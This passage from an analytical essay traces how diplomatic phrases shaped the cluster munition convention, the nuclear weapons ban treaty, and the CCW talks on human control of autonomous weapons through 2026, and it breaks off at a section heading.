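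Some governments preferred to quote a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only duds with armed fuzes and could be as low as 0.06 per cent for the M85. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid, testers fire 5,000 bomblets and find 350 duds, 35 of them armed, so the failure rate is 7 per cent but the "dangerous" rate is 0.7 per cent. The other 315 duds still contain explosive, and King and colleagues found that rough handling could arm a dud and set it off.

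Older bomblets failed more often. Human Rights Watch reports test failure rates of 3 to 14 per cent for the American M42 and M46, which Israel used in much larger numbers. The best argument against any percentage limit, though, is that even a low failure rate leaves many duds when enough submunitions are fired. If only 1 per cent of the four million fired into Lebanon had failed, 40,000 duds would have remained.

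King, Dullum and Østern presented their study in Vienna, at a meeting for which 138 states had registered. Borrie thinks it had more immediate effect than any other study in the negotiations. Slovakia, Switzerland and Britain continued to defend self-destructing bomblets, but they persuaded fewer and fewer delegations. After Lithuania withdrew from the convention, Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study unchanged. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects new claims that a submunition can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat.

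### Five conditions, all of them required

States adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. In the text held by the Parliament of Australia, Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. The definition excludes munitions that release flares or smoke, are only for air defence, or produce electronic effects. It also excludes any munition that meets all five further conditions. The M396, a common Israeli artillery shell that carries M85 bomblets, can be checked against these conditions.

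| Condition for exemption | M396 shell with M85 bomblets |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | 292 grams |
| Each detects and engages a single target | No, it explodes on impact |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | No, it has a mechanical fuze with a delay |
| Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it | No |

The shell fails all five conditions, and failing any one would have been enough to ban it. Article 2 sets no failure rate, so even an M85 that always exploded as intended would be illegal. France, which had coordinated the governments seeking exceptions, withdrew its own self-destructing model, the Ogre, whose shells each held 63 bomblets of 244 grams. The exemption fits the sensor-fuzed weapons that Germany wanted to keep, which carry a few large submunitions that each detect and attack a vehicle. Canada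 copied all five conditions into its *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014).

The exemption begins by stating its purpose, which is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". This ties the rule to the old ban on indiscriminate weapons in international humanitarian law. According to an introduction to the convention in the United Nations legal library, people had called cluster munitions illegal mainly because of their indiscriminate effects. The argument that they cause unnecessary suffering was weaker, since their fragments wound soldiers much as those of other shells do.

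The phrase "unacceptable harm" got as far as the convention's preamble, which recalls the Oslo Declaration and repeats its words. To join the final negotiations in Dublin, governments also had to subscribe to a declaration agreed in Wellington in February 2008 that used the phrase. The *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs records that the Wellington declaration welcomed talks on a treaty "prohibiting cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The declaration also welcomed the latest draft, whose articles no longer used the phrase to limit the ban.

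### Who has to prove what

Moyes, who later wrote about "meaningful human control" for Article 36, and the academic Brian Rappert have argued that the structure of Article 2 was the convention's real innovation. Under IHL, an army may normally use a weapon unless critics show that it breaks a general rule, and in the CCW governments had for years answered such criticism by saying that their own use was lawful. The Vienna draft instead presumed that every weapon with explosive submunitions was banned, and those who wanted to keep one had to justify it. Rappert and Moyes add that governments which used cluster munitions seldom made a sustained case for their military value.

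The landmine campaign had also shifted the burden of proof, but it did so by argument, when the ICRC asked officers to show that mines had ever mattered in war. In the cluster munition talks, the draft text shifted the burden, because a delegation's weapon would be banned unless the delegation spoke up for it.

Moyes had lobbied for this structure, so he had reason to think it decisive. Another explanation is that most of the states in Vienna had no cluster munitions to give up. About 15 governments, mostly allies of the United States, wanted exceptions, and they complained that countries with no stake in the weapons were outvoting those that had one. The CCW gives this explanation some support, because the same phrase was of little use there, where Russia and China could block the result. In June 2007 the European Union proposed that the CCW negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions "that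 cause unacceptable harm to civilians". That November the CCW's members agreed only to "negotiate a proposal", while striking a balance between military and humanitarian considerations. They spent nearly seven weeks on it in 2008 without agreeing on a text.

The reversal also has a drawback, because a weapon can be illegal even if nobody has shown that it harms civilians. For example, the legal limit is nine suitable submunitions per shell, but no study found that a tenth makes the harm unacceptable.

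### What the allies kept

The United States stayed away from the Oslo process but lobbied the allies who took part. Its main worry was "interoperability", the ability of allied forces to fight together. Late in 2007 American embassies circulated a paper in NATO capitals about the draft's ban on assisting anyone with prohibited acts. Washington argued that the allies could tolerate similar wording in the mine treaty only because they did not regard mines as central to their defence. It said cluster munitions were different, and that the ban on assistance would disrupt joint planning, training and supply.

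Article 21 was the concession that lets parties take part in military operations with states outside the convention that might use cluster munitions, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1". Parties still may not use, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or expressly request their use where they alone control the choice of munitions. A British officer can therefore help to run a campaign in which American aircraft drop cluster bombs, but cannot ask for them if the choice is Britain's alone. The same article requires parties to make their "best efforts to discourage" others from using them.

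How much help a party may give its allies is still open to argument. Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* lists joint operations, transit and foreign stockpiles among the matters that need interpretation. Britain and Germany, two of the governments that won Article 21, had also wanted a transition period in which they could keep using banned weapons until replacements arrived, but the convention has none.

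### From mine victims to "victim assistance"

The Oslo Declaration also promised "adequate provision of care and rehabilitation" to survivors. The wording on this grew stronger from one treaty to the next. The 1997 mine treaty has no article on victims, but its article on international cooperation requires each party "in a position to do so" to help with their care, rehabilitation and return to social and economic life. This duty falls mainly on donors, and a government can avoid it by deciding that it is not in a position to help.

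Campaigners had fought hard for even that much. Ten years later, according to Borrie, almost every delegation in Vienna readily agreed to go further, and he credits Handicap International and the Landmine Survivors Network with significant influence on the text. On the eve of the Oslo conference, Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his hands and feet to an American submunition, spoke at the campaigners' forum. Handicap International then organised a group of survivors who argued for the ban as campaigners, not just as witnesses.

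The convention's definition of victims extends well beyond the people a bomblet hits. It includes people who have suffered psychological injury, economic loss or "social marginalisation", and "their affected families and communities". Handicap International had just published research on what cluster munitions did to families and communities, including the loss of land. Article 5 requires each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims in areas it controls. Each party must also make a plan and a budget, and consult victims about them. *Cluster Bombs*, by the campaign group Mines Action Canada, calls this the highest standard so far in international law, and comparison with the mine treaty supports that judgement.

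Article 5 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions makes the country where victims live responsible for assisting them, even if that country is poor and never used the weapon. In January 2007 the Cluster Munition Coalition had called for "special responsibility for users of cluster munitions", but Article 5 imposes none.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons reuses the phrase and much of the article. Its Article 6, "Victim assistance and environmental remediation", requires parties to "adequately provide age- and gender-sensitive assistance", the same words as in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. This is good evidence that the drafters worked from the cluster munition text. They did not copy its broad definition of a victim, and the duty is towards "individuals" affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons.

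The nuclear treaty contains a version of what the CMC had asked for. Article 7 gives any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to help affected parties. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other governments carried out the tests, must do the work.

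## How did "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" lead to a nuclear ban treaty?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The parties, now 191, meet about every five years to review progress and try to adopt a final document by consensus.

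The preamble to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty opens with "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". The UN General Assembly had already declared in 1961, by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, that using nuclear weapons would "exceed even the scope of war". *Tracing Notions about Catastrophic Humanitarian Consequences* (Caughley, 2013) sets out this history and describes the phrase "catastrophic humanitarian consequences", which governments agreed on in 2010, as "in part a restatement" of the 1968 preamble. Campaigners therefore cannot claim to have originated the idea, and there is no good evidence that they coined the phrase.

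### What the doctors added

In 1980 two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Russian Yevgeny Chazov, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Its members worked out what a nuclear explosion would do to a city's hospitals, blood supplies and burn beds, and concluded that doctors could do almost nothing for the survivors. In 1983 the World Health Assembly, where governments set the World Health Organization's policy, endorsed an expert committee's finding that no health service could prepare for such a catastrophe. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

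The 1968 preamble is about nuclear war, but the doctors' reasoning also applies to a single bomb on one city, which would be enough to overwhelm the hospitals. They have kept to that reasoning ever since. When IPPNW (2026) addressed a conference on the nuclear ban treaty this December, its speaker, the Finnish neurologist Kati Juva, began by saying that medicine requires prevention when there is no cure.

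IPPNW also joined lawyers and peace groups in lobbying for a ruling from the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the court advised that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, which left nuclear weapons as the only weapons of mass destruction without a comprehensive ban. In 2007 IPPNW's Australian branch launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), modelled on the landmine campaign.

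### A phrase that governments agreed first

On 20 April 2010, two weeks before that year's NPT review conference, the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that nuclear weapons threatened future generations and even the survival of humanity. He appealed to governments to make sure that nobody used them again, "regardless of their views on the legality of such use". His appeal allowed governments that still disagreed about the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion to agree about the harm.

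At the conference, Switzerland's foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, asked to put the humanitarian aspect at the centre of the debate. The final document of 28 May expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and reaffirmed that all states must comply with IHL at all times. None of the 189 parties, including the five with nuclear weapons, objected. The timing suggests that the ICRC had some influence, but it is not known who first put the three words together.

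Campaigners then took up the phrase. An article in the final issue of Reaching Critical Will's conference newsletter (the issue led by Acheson 2010, *Thinking beyond the NPT review process*) welcomed the wording as "an advance in banning use of nuclear weapons". Campaigners were already close to some of the governments involved. In *Towards Nuclear Abolition*, ICAN's report on the conference, Wright (2010) thanked Norway's UN mission and Jody Williams, who had led the landmine campaign.

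On the scale of uptake, the phrase therefore began at level three, as agreed text, and later became a campaign slogan. Anyone who used it was quoting words the nuclear powers had themselves agreed to. The Acronym Institute (2016), a British disarmament group, did so in a paper on deterrence, pointing out that states in nuclear alliances had endorsed the 2010 wording along with the five nuclear powers.

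### From 16 signatures to 159

In May 2012, at an NPT meeting in Vienna, Switzerland read out a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons on behalf of 16 states, including the Holy See. The number of states supporting such statements grew to 35 that October, 80 in April 2013, 125 in October 2013, 155 in October 2014 and 159 in April 2015, more than four-fifths of the NPT's parties.

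The statements were easy to sign because they did not call for a treaty. Japan still refused to join in April 2013 because the text said that nobody should use nuclear weapons again "under any circumstances", and Japan relies on American nuclear protection. It signed in October, after the sponsors changed other passages.

Meanwhile, Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian foreign minister who had started the cluster munition talks, announced a conference on the effects of a nuclear detonation. It took place in Oslo in March 2013 with 127 states. Mexico hosted a second in Nayarit in February 2014 with 146 states, and Austria hosted a third in Vienna that December with 158. The five nuclear-weapon states did not attend the first two conferences, but the United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna.

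The conferences heard from relief agencies, doctors and scientists. Their main finding, as Austria summarized it for ten governments in May 2026, was that neither any group of states nor the whole humanitarian system could respond adequately to a nuclear detonation (United Nations, 2026). Doctors had made the same argument in the 1980s. It gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to insist on a say, because they too would face fallout, refugees and failed harvests. At the end of the Nayarit meeting, its Mexican chair said the time had come to negotiate a legally binding instrument, though this was his own view, not an agreed conclusion.

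### The "legal gap"

Concern about the consequences of nuclear weapons does not by itself require a new treaty. Two campaign groups linked that concern to a ban in a joint paper, *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons*, published in the spring of 2014. They were Article 36, where Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash worked after the cluster munition campaign, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the parent organisation of Reaching Critical Will. The groups argued that it was an anomaly that the law banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, and that states could correct this without waiting for the countries that owned the weapons. The mine and cluster munition treaties had shown that such a negotiation was possible.

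On 9 December 2014, at the close of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged in its own name to work "to fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". The two groups used the phrase in a title, *Filling the Legal Gap*, the following spring. Campaigners had published the argument before Austria's pledge, but they may have taken the wording from it. Campaigners and sympathetic diplomats were talking constantly, as they had been when "unacceptable harm" emerged.

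The phrase "legal gap" was usefully ambiguous. Campaigners meant that no treaty banned nuclear weapons, but a cautious government could take it to mean that the agreements needed to carry out Article VI of the NPT were still missing. The pledge asked states to look for "effective measures", a term from Article VI, and did not mention a ban treaty.

By the end of the NPT review conference in May 2015, 107 states had endorsed the pledge, which Austria had renamed the Humanitarian Pledge. The number eventually reached 127. The conference produced no final document because the United States blocked consensus over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The failure helped those who said the NPT alone would never deliver disarmament.

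Allies of the United States denied that there was a legal gap. They argued that the NPT already provided the legal framework for disarmament, but that the political conditions were missing. They had a point, since a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a ban without the nuclear powers would leave those powers' legal position largely unchanged. Supporters replied that a ban would stigmatise the weapons and make it harder for other countries to help with them.

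### The votes

In December 2015 the General Assembly set up a working group on nuclear disarmament, which met in Geneva the next year. Any state could attend and none could veto its report. The nuclear-armed states stayed away. In August 2016 Australia, which opposed a ban, insisted on a vote on the report, which recommended starting negotiations in 2017.

| Date | What states voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
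|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | General Assembly resolution based on the Humanitarian Pledge | 139 | 29 | 17 |
| August 2016 | Working group report recommending negotiations | 68 | 22 | 13 |
| October 2016 | Mandate for negotiations, in the Assembly's disarmament committee | 123 | 38 | 16 |
| December 2016 | The same mandate, in the full General Assembly | 113 | 35 | 13 |
| July 2017 | Text of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 122 | 1 | 1 |

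Before the October vote, the United States circulated a paper urging its NATO allies to vote against holding negotiations. It had lobbied them similarly over cluster munitions. Almost all of them voted no, including Norway, which had hosted the first conference, and Denmark, another of the original 16 signatories. The Netherlands abstained, took part in the negotiations under pressure from its parliament, and then cast the only vote against the treaty. The final count is a poor measure of opposition because most opponents did not take part in the negotiations.

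### What went into the preamble

The opening paragraph of the 2017 treaty's preamble on the weapons' effects has two forerunners.

| Text | The danger | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| NPT preamble, 1968 | "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" | A "consequent need" to make every effort to avert such a war |
| NPT review conference, 2010 | "the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" | All states must comply with international law, including IHL |
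| Ban treaty preamble, 2017 | "the catastrophic humanitarian consequences that would result from any use of nuclear weapons" | A "consequent need to completely eliminate such weapons" |

The drafters took their description of the danger almost word for word from the final document of the 2010 NPT Review Conference. They also kept the phrase "consequent need" from the 1968 NPT, but replaced the remedy that followed it. This is grafting in Price's sense, because a diplomat who knew the NPT would find both halves of the resulting sentence familiar.

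Another paragraph copies the mine treaty's language about "the role of public conscience" and credits the Red Cross, campaign groups and the *hibakusha*, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The first article begins "never under any circumstances", as do the first articles of the chemical, mine and cluster munition treaties. The phrase "legal gap" does not appear in the treaty. It had reached level three in the General Assembly's 2015 resolution and was no longer needed after that.

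The phrase helped bring about the treaty but did not make it inevitable. The 1968 sentence had existed for more than 40 years without leading to a ban. In 1997, Costa Rica had also circulated at the UN a model treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but that plan depended on the states that owned the weapons. After 2010, a group of governments decided to go ahead without those states. The landmine and cluster munition treaties and the failure of 2015 probably influenced that decision at least as much as any wording. The phrase gave the group a subject on which to bring together 159 states before asking them for anything harder.

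### Deterrence and the consequences

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced they did not intend ever to join it. They said it disregarded "the realities of the international security environment" and that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years.

"Security environment" had become a standard term among the nuclear-armed states, implying that disarmament has to wait until relations between states improve. In a 2018 working paper, the United States proposed creating the right environment for disarmament, and a working group on the idea first met in Washington in July 2019. The other standard term was "step by step", which meant a test ban, a halt to producing material for bombs, and American and Russian reductions before anyone discussed abolition. Several allies preferred the term "building blocks".

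Campaigners answered that the steps had stopped. The 1996 test ban treaty is still not in force, and the Conference on Disarmament, where the next step was supposed to begin, has negotiated nothing since then. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. A civil society statement published by the Canadian group Science for Peace also reversed the implication of the other term, arguing that a dangerous environment "demands bolder action".

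A harder objection is that nuclear weapons deter war because their consequences would be as catastrophic as the doctors said. A leader who expects to lose a few divisions may gamble on a war, but one who expects to lose every major city probably will not. On this view, the humanitarian conferences showed why deterrence works. A ban might even make large conventional wars more likely, and such wars killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century.

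The campaign replies that a nuclear threat deters only if a government might carry it out, so deterrence cannot eliminate the risk of use. Accidents and false alarms add to that risk. A 2014 study by the British think tank Chatham House listed 13 occasions since 1962 when states came close to using nuclear weapons. People in countries that never agreed to take the risk would share the consequences.

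The absence of nuclear use since 1945 does not show which of the two positions is right. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 per cent each year, independent of other years, the chance of 80 years without use would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. With an annual chance of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 92 per cent. Eighty years without use is therefore unsurprising in either case, although the annual risk is ten times as high in the first. A supporter of deterrence can also accept the 1 per cent figure and argue that preventing wars was worth the risk.

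The evidence on consequences shows how bad the use of nuclear weapons would be, but not how likely it is or how many wars the weapons have prevented. The phrase "any use" does bear on part of the dispute, because some military plans assume that a state could use a few small weapons and stop there. Such plans look much less reasonable if even one detonation would be a catastrophe that nobody could manage.

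The nuclear-armed states say they have always understood the consequences. Yet in 2024, Russia, France and Britain voted against the General Assembly resolution that set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war.

### The words "any use" in May 2026

The next two NPT review conferences, in 2022 and in April and May 2026, also failed to agree on a document. In 2026 the phrase itself was in dispute. The president's draft of 18 May recognised the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of "any use of nuclear weapons" but no longer expressed "deep concern" about them.

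The United States asked the conference to change "any use of nuclear weapons" to "nuclear war", citing the 1968 preamble. France and Britain supported returning to that text. Russia argued that a treaty's preamble outranked a 2010 document and that the preamble's language was broader. It wanted the paragraph deleted if others would not accept the older wording. All four states had accepted the 2010 wording but were now using the older text to argue against it.

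Austria, speaking for ten governments, wanted the full 2010 sentence back. Egypt pointed out that the 2022 draft had still expressed deep concern, and asked what had happened since then to make anyone less concerned. Mexico asked what had changed since 2010 and said the scientific evidence had only grown. Norway suggested that dropping "any", as the 2022 draft had done, might be a compromise. When the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, asked whether there was strong objection to the 2010 language, Russia and Britain objected.

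In the last draft, the phrase applied only to "nuclear war". Rauf attributes the change to Russian pressure, but the transcript shows that the United States, France and Britain also asked for it. The draft still mentioned the ban treaty, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The news agency IPS (2026) also highlighted the draft's references to the humanitarian and environmental effects of nuclear testing.

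Viet never put the draft forward for adoption. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line and Iran refused to accept it. The dispute over the phrase was not the main reason, and the American delegate said afterwards that his government had been ready to join consensus on the final draft. Because the parties could not agree on a replacement, the 2010 wording remains the last they have all accepted.

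### The ban treaty's own review

The ban treaty entered into force in January 2021. About a hundred states have signed or joined it, none of which has nuclear weapons. Switzerland, which had pressed for humanitarian language in 2010, voted to adopt it in 2017 but has not signed.

The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It opened with a video message from UN secretary-general António Guterres, reported in allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). He repeated the treaty preamble's reasoning that only total elimination can guarantee that nobody will use nuclear weapons again. The parties agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

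Unlike the NPT's parties, the ban treaty's parties also adopted a declaration. The passages quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) are mostly about security. They challenge "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and call nuclear weapons "an acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state". Since 2023 Austria has coordinated the parties' work on presenting their case as a matter of their own security. The nuclear powers had always preferred to argue in terms of security.

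## What happened to "meaningful human control" in the talks on autonomous weapons?

Diplomats took most of their vocabulary for the human role in autonomous weapons from three documents published within five months. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons" before any army had them. Two days later the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, which required autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In April 2013 the campaign group Article 36 published a paper calling for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

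The three phrases led to different arguments. A ban on "fully autonomous" weapons needed a definition, so governments could dispute whether a machine met it, or whether such machines existed at all. The Pentagon's phrase applied only to American forces and left them to decide what level of judgement was appropriate. With "meaningful human control", Article 36 wanted governments to settle what people must still do in every attack, however capable the machine.

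Later in 2013, the CCW's members told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. More such meetings followed until the GGE first met in 2017.

### What Article 36 meant

Article 36 started from the premise that most people would reject a machine that applied force with no human control. It also held that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer recommends it, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. The group therefore argued that human control has to be substantial, and it used "meaningful" to describe that threshold.

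Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) uses "meaningful human control" as a "placeholder" for the idea that some human control is necessary and that states still have to work out how much. The group thought "sufficient" or "necessary" could have replaced "meaningful", but it had minor reasons for preferring "meaningful". The word was general, whereas "appropriate" depended on context, and it left room for concerns about human dignity, whereas "sufficient" suggested a bare minimum.

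The last two words of the phrase, "individual attacks", matter more to the legal argument. IHL places its duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, who must also call it off if the facts change. Article 36 concluded that a machine may not move from one attack to another unless a person makes the legal judgements again each time. Because the law addresses people rather than machines, the argument does not depend on how well the machine can tell a tank from a bus.

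The law does not fix the size of an attack, however. A single attack can involve several strikes on several objects. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to interpret the term more and more broadly, until a commander could approve a week of strikes across a province as one "attack", based on a single legal judgement. The rules would still be in force but would protect civilians much less.

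The group proposed four key elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. The commander needs accurate information about the intended result, the weapon and the place where it will operate. A person must make a timely judgement and have some chance to intervene later. There must be accountability for both the commander and the wider system that built and maintained the weapon.

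### One munition, two missions

Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks have stopped in a valley. She has a loitering munition, which is a small drone with a warhead. It circles until its sensors detect something that fits a stored description of a target, then dives on it. Article 36 calls such a description a target profile. Here the profile is the heat of a running engine and the outline of a tracked vehicle. She limits the munition to an area two kilometres by two kilometres for 20 minutes. A reconnaissance drone flew over the area five minutes ago and found no civilians.

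Now suppose she launches the same munition with the same profile, but lets it search an area 20 kilometres by 20 for six hours. The software is the same, but the area is 100 times as large and the search lasts 18 times as long.

Some harmless vehicles, such as bulldozers and armoured ambulances, also fit the profile. If one of these crosses any given four square kilometres once every ten hours on average, such a vehicle will be in the search area on about one in 30 short missions, while about 60 will pass through it on each long mission. The munition can strike only once, and its target depends on which matching vehicle it finds first.

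The long mission uses the same technology but is weaker on most of Article 36's elements. By its end, the commander's information about the area is more than six hours old. On the short mission she judged an attack on a particular group of tanks, but on the long one she approved an attack on any vehicle that might fit the profile, including those that arrived long after her order. If she has a radio link and can see the munition's sensor feed, she can partly make up for this by calling off the attack.

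Article 36 set no numerical threshold for meaningful control, because its tests interact. A narrower target profile might justify a larger area, and a large area at sea, where there is less to hit by mistake, might be easier to understand than a small one on land. The group wanted states to apply such tests when they review new weapons, under a new legal duty to ensure human control. Without that duty, it thought, reviews would check weapons only against existing rules, which autonomy could weaken.

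### The wording, document by document

The words for the human role changed at least six times between 2019 and 2026.

| Date | Wording | Author | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | US Defense Department | A rule for American forces, about judgement |
| April 2013 | "meaningful human control over individual attacks" | Article 36 | Control, with a threshold and a unit it applies to |
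| November 2019 | "human responsibility" and "human-machine interaction" | CCW members, in their guiding principles | No standard of human control |
| May 2023 | "control" | GGE, in its report | Control needed for compliance with the law, without the word "human" |
| November 2024 | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" | GGE chair, in a draft | A ban on systems that operate without it |
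| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | GGE chair, in a draft | Judgement comes first, the ban has gone, and states "should" take five measures |
| July 2026 | human judgement and control | GGE chair, in a draft report | Four measures, without the limit to military objects |
| September 2026 | "control and human judgement" | GGE, in its final report | "Human" qualifies only judgement, and some measures have gone |

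In the eleven guiding principles of 2019, states agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the weapons were used lawfully. The word "control" appeared only in the military phrase "command and control". The principles were easy to accept because they did not commit a government to any particular amount of human involvement.

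Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, circulated a draft on 26 November 2024 that went much further. Digital Watch reports that it would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operated without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This was close to what campaigners had asked for, except that they wanted the control to be "meaningful" rather than "context-appropriate".

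The new phrase combined the earlier ones. The Pentagon's directive had used "appropriate" and "human judgment", Article 36 and British ministers had used "control", and only "context" was new. The result looks much like a compromise between the American and the campaign wording, though nobody has shown that the chair deliberately assembled it from these parts. Article 36 disliked "appropriate" because its meaning varies with the situation, and the new phrase made that variation explicit.

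The United States still objected to the combination. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will, it told the GGE that human control was a new term and not a requirement of IHL. It said that states meant different things by the various phrases about control and judgement, and that joining them in a "single package" would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to detail the existing rules and the measures that help armies follow them.

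Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a background paper by In den Bosch on "meaningful human control". Varella (2025) recorded in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that states were still debating what the phrase meant that September. At the September session, 42 states said jointly that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted over 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

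By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS draft no longer contained a ban on systems that lacked human control. It said instead that human judgement and control "is needed" and listed measures through which states "should" ensure it. Under these measures, a human would assess the legal obligations, and states would limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of strikes a system could carry out on its own. The system would not change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning, and there would be a way to switch it off or make it destroy or disable itself. It would also be confined to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

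These are very nearly the tests that Article 36 had proposed, and the commander on the long mission could not easily have met them. So although the campaign lost the word "meaningful", an official draft included much of what the word stood for, but only as things that states should do. Reaching Critical Will noted in January 2026 that the draft had nothing on predictability and reliability, and by July the chair had added a paragraph on them.

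### The last week in Geneva

The ten days of talks left in 2026 were partly about deciding what to give up. In March, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The chair circulated a full draft report on 7 July.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep paragraph 36 of the July draft, which required human judgement and control, and to keep the detail of its four measures. The ICRC also regretted that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects become targets only because of how someone uses them. If soldiers ride in a civilian bus, for instance, it may be a lawful target in the morning but no longer be one by the time a weapon finds it.

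The final session began on 31 August. On 3 September, the chair issued a revised draft and explained his cuts, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, because he could find no verb that everyone would accept. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

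He also changed a passage on understanding the weapons. He thought it was difficult to ensure that people understood a system, so states would now ensure only that people could understand it. He left the paragraphs on the human role for an informal session that evening and asked delegations to treat them as a package.

Switzerland called the revised text "a minimum substantive basis" and warned against any further deletion. Austria also called it a minimum, and Brazil said that more dilution would be "untenable". On Friday evening, all three countries accepted a text with even less substance.

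Delegates' statements show roughly what was cut from the report. On Friday, shortly before the last meeting, Türkiye's delegate said her government understood paragraph 36(d) as not ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, according to a United Nations transcript. A week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the report. The December 2025 draft had included these limits, so they were apparently removed in the final hours. France said the report also lacked legal reviews for modified weapons and technical standards for testing. Panama said it lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and any mention of ethics.

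The wording of the requirement had changed too. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the week after adoption, the chair and the American delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", as Türkiye's delegate had. The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition, so one odd phrase would mean little, but three speakers used the same word order. Read literally, the phrase applies "human" only to judgement. A government that denies that the law requires human control can accept "control" by a planning process or software, as long as human judgement is involved at some point. Italy and Panama still spoke of human judgement and control, and a French interpreter's rendering had humans exercising control over the weapons, so not everyone read the text this way.

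It is harder to establish who asked for the cuts, because the decisive talks were informal and left no public transcript. Austria blamed "a few delegations" that had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. In The Express Tribune (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a stronger text, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. The American objections of 2025 fit her account, but they do not show who asked for any particular deletion.

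The GGE did agree on a description of the weapons for the first time. On the Friday, the chair recorded that the description depended on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the purpose a system was designed for or on its primary function. Mine negotiators had closed a very similar loophole in 1997 by dropping the word "primarily". In the invented example, the commander's munition would count as an autonomous weapon even on the short mission, because it could also fly the long one.

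In 2016, Article 36 suggested defining autonomous weapons as systems that operate without the necessary human control, so that the definition itself would identify what was unacceptable. The 2026 description instead covers both acceptable and unacceptable systems, so the rules on control have to separate them.

### What Türkiye and Russia put on record

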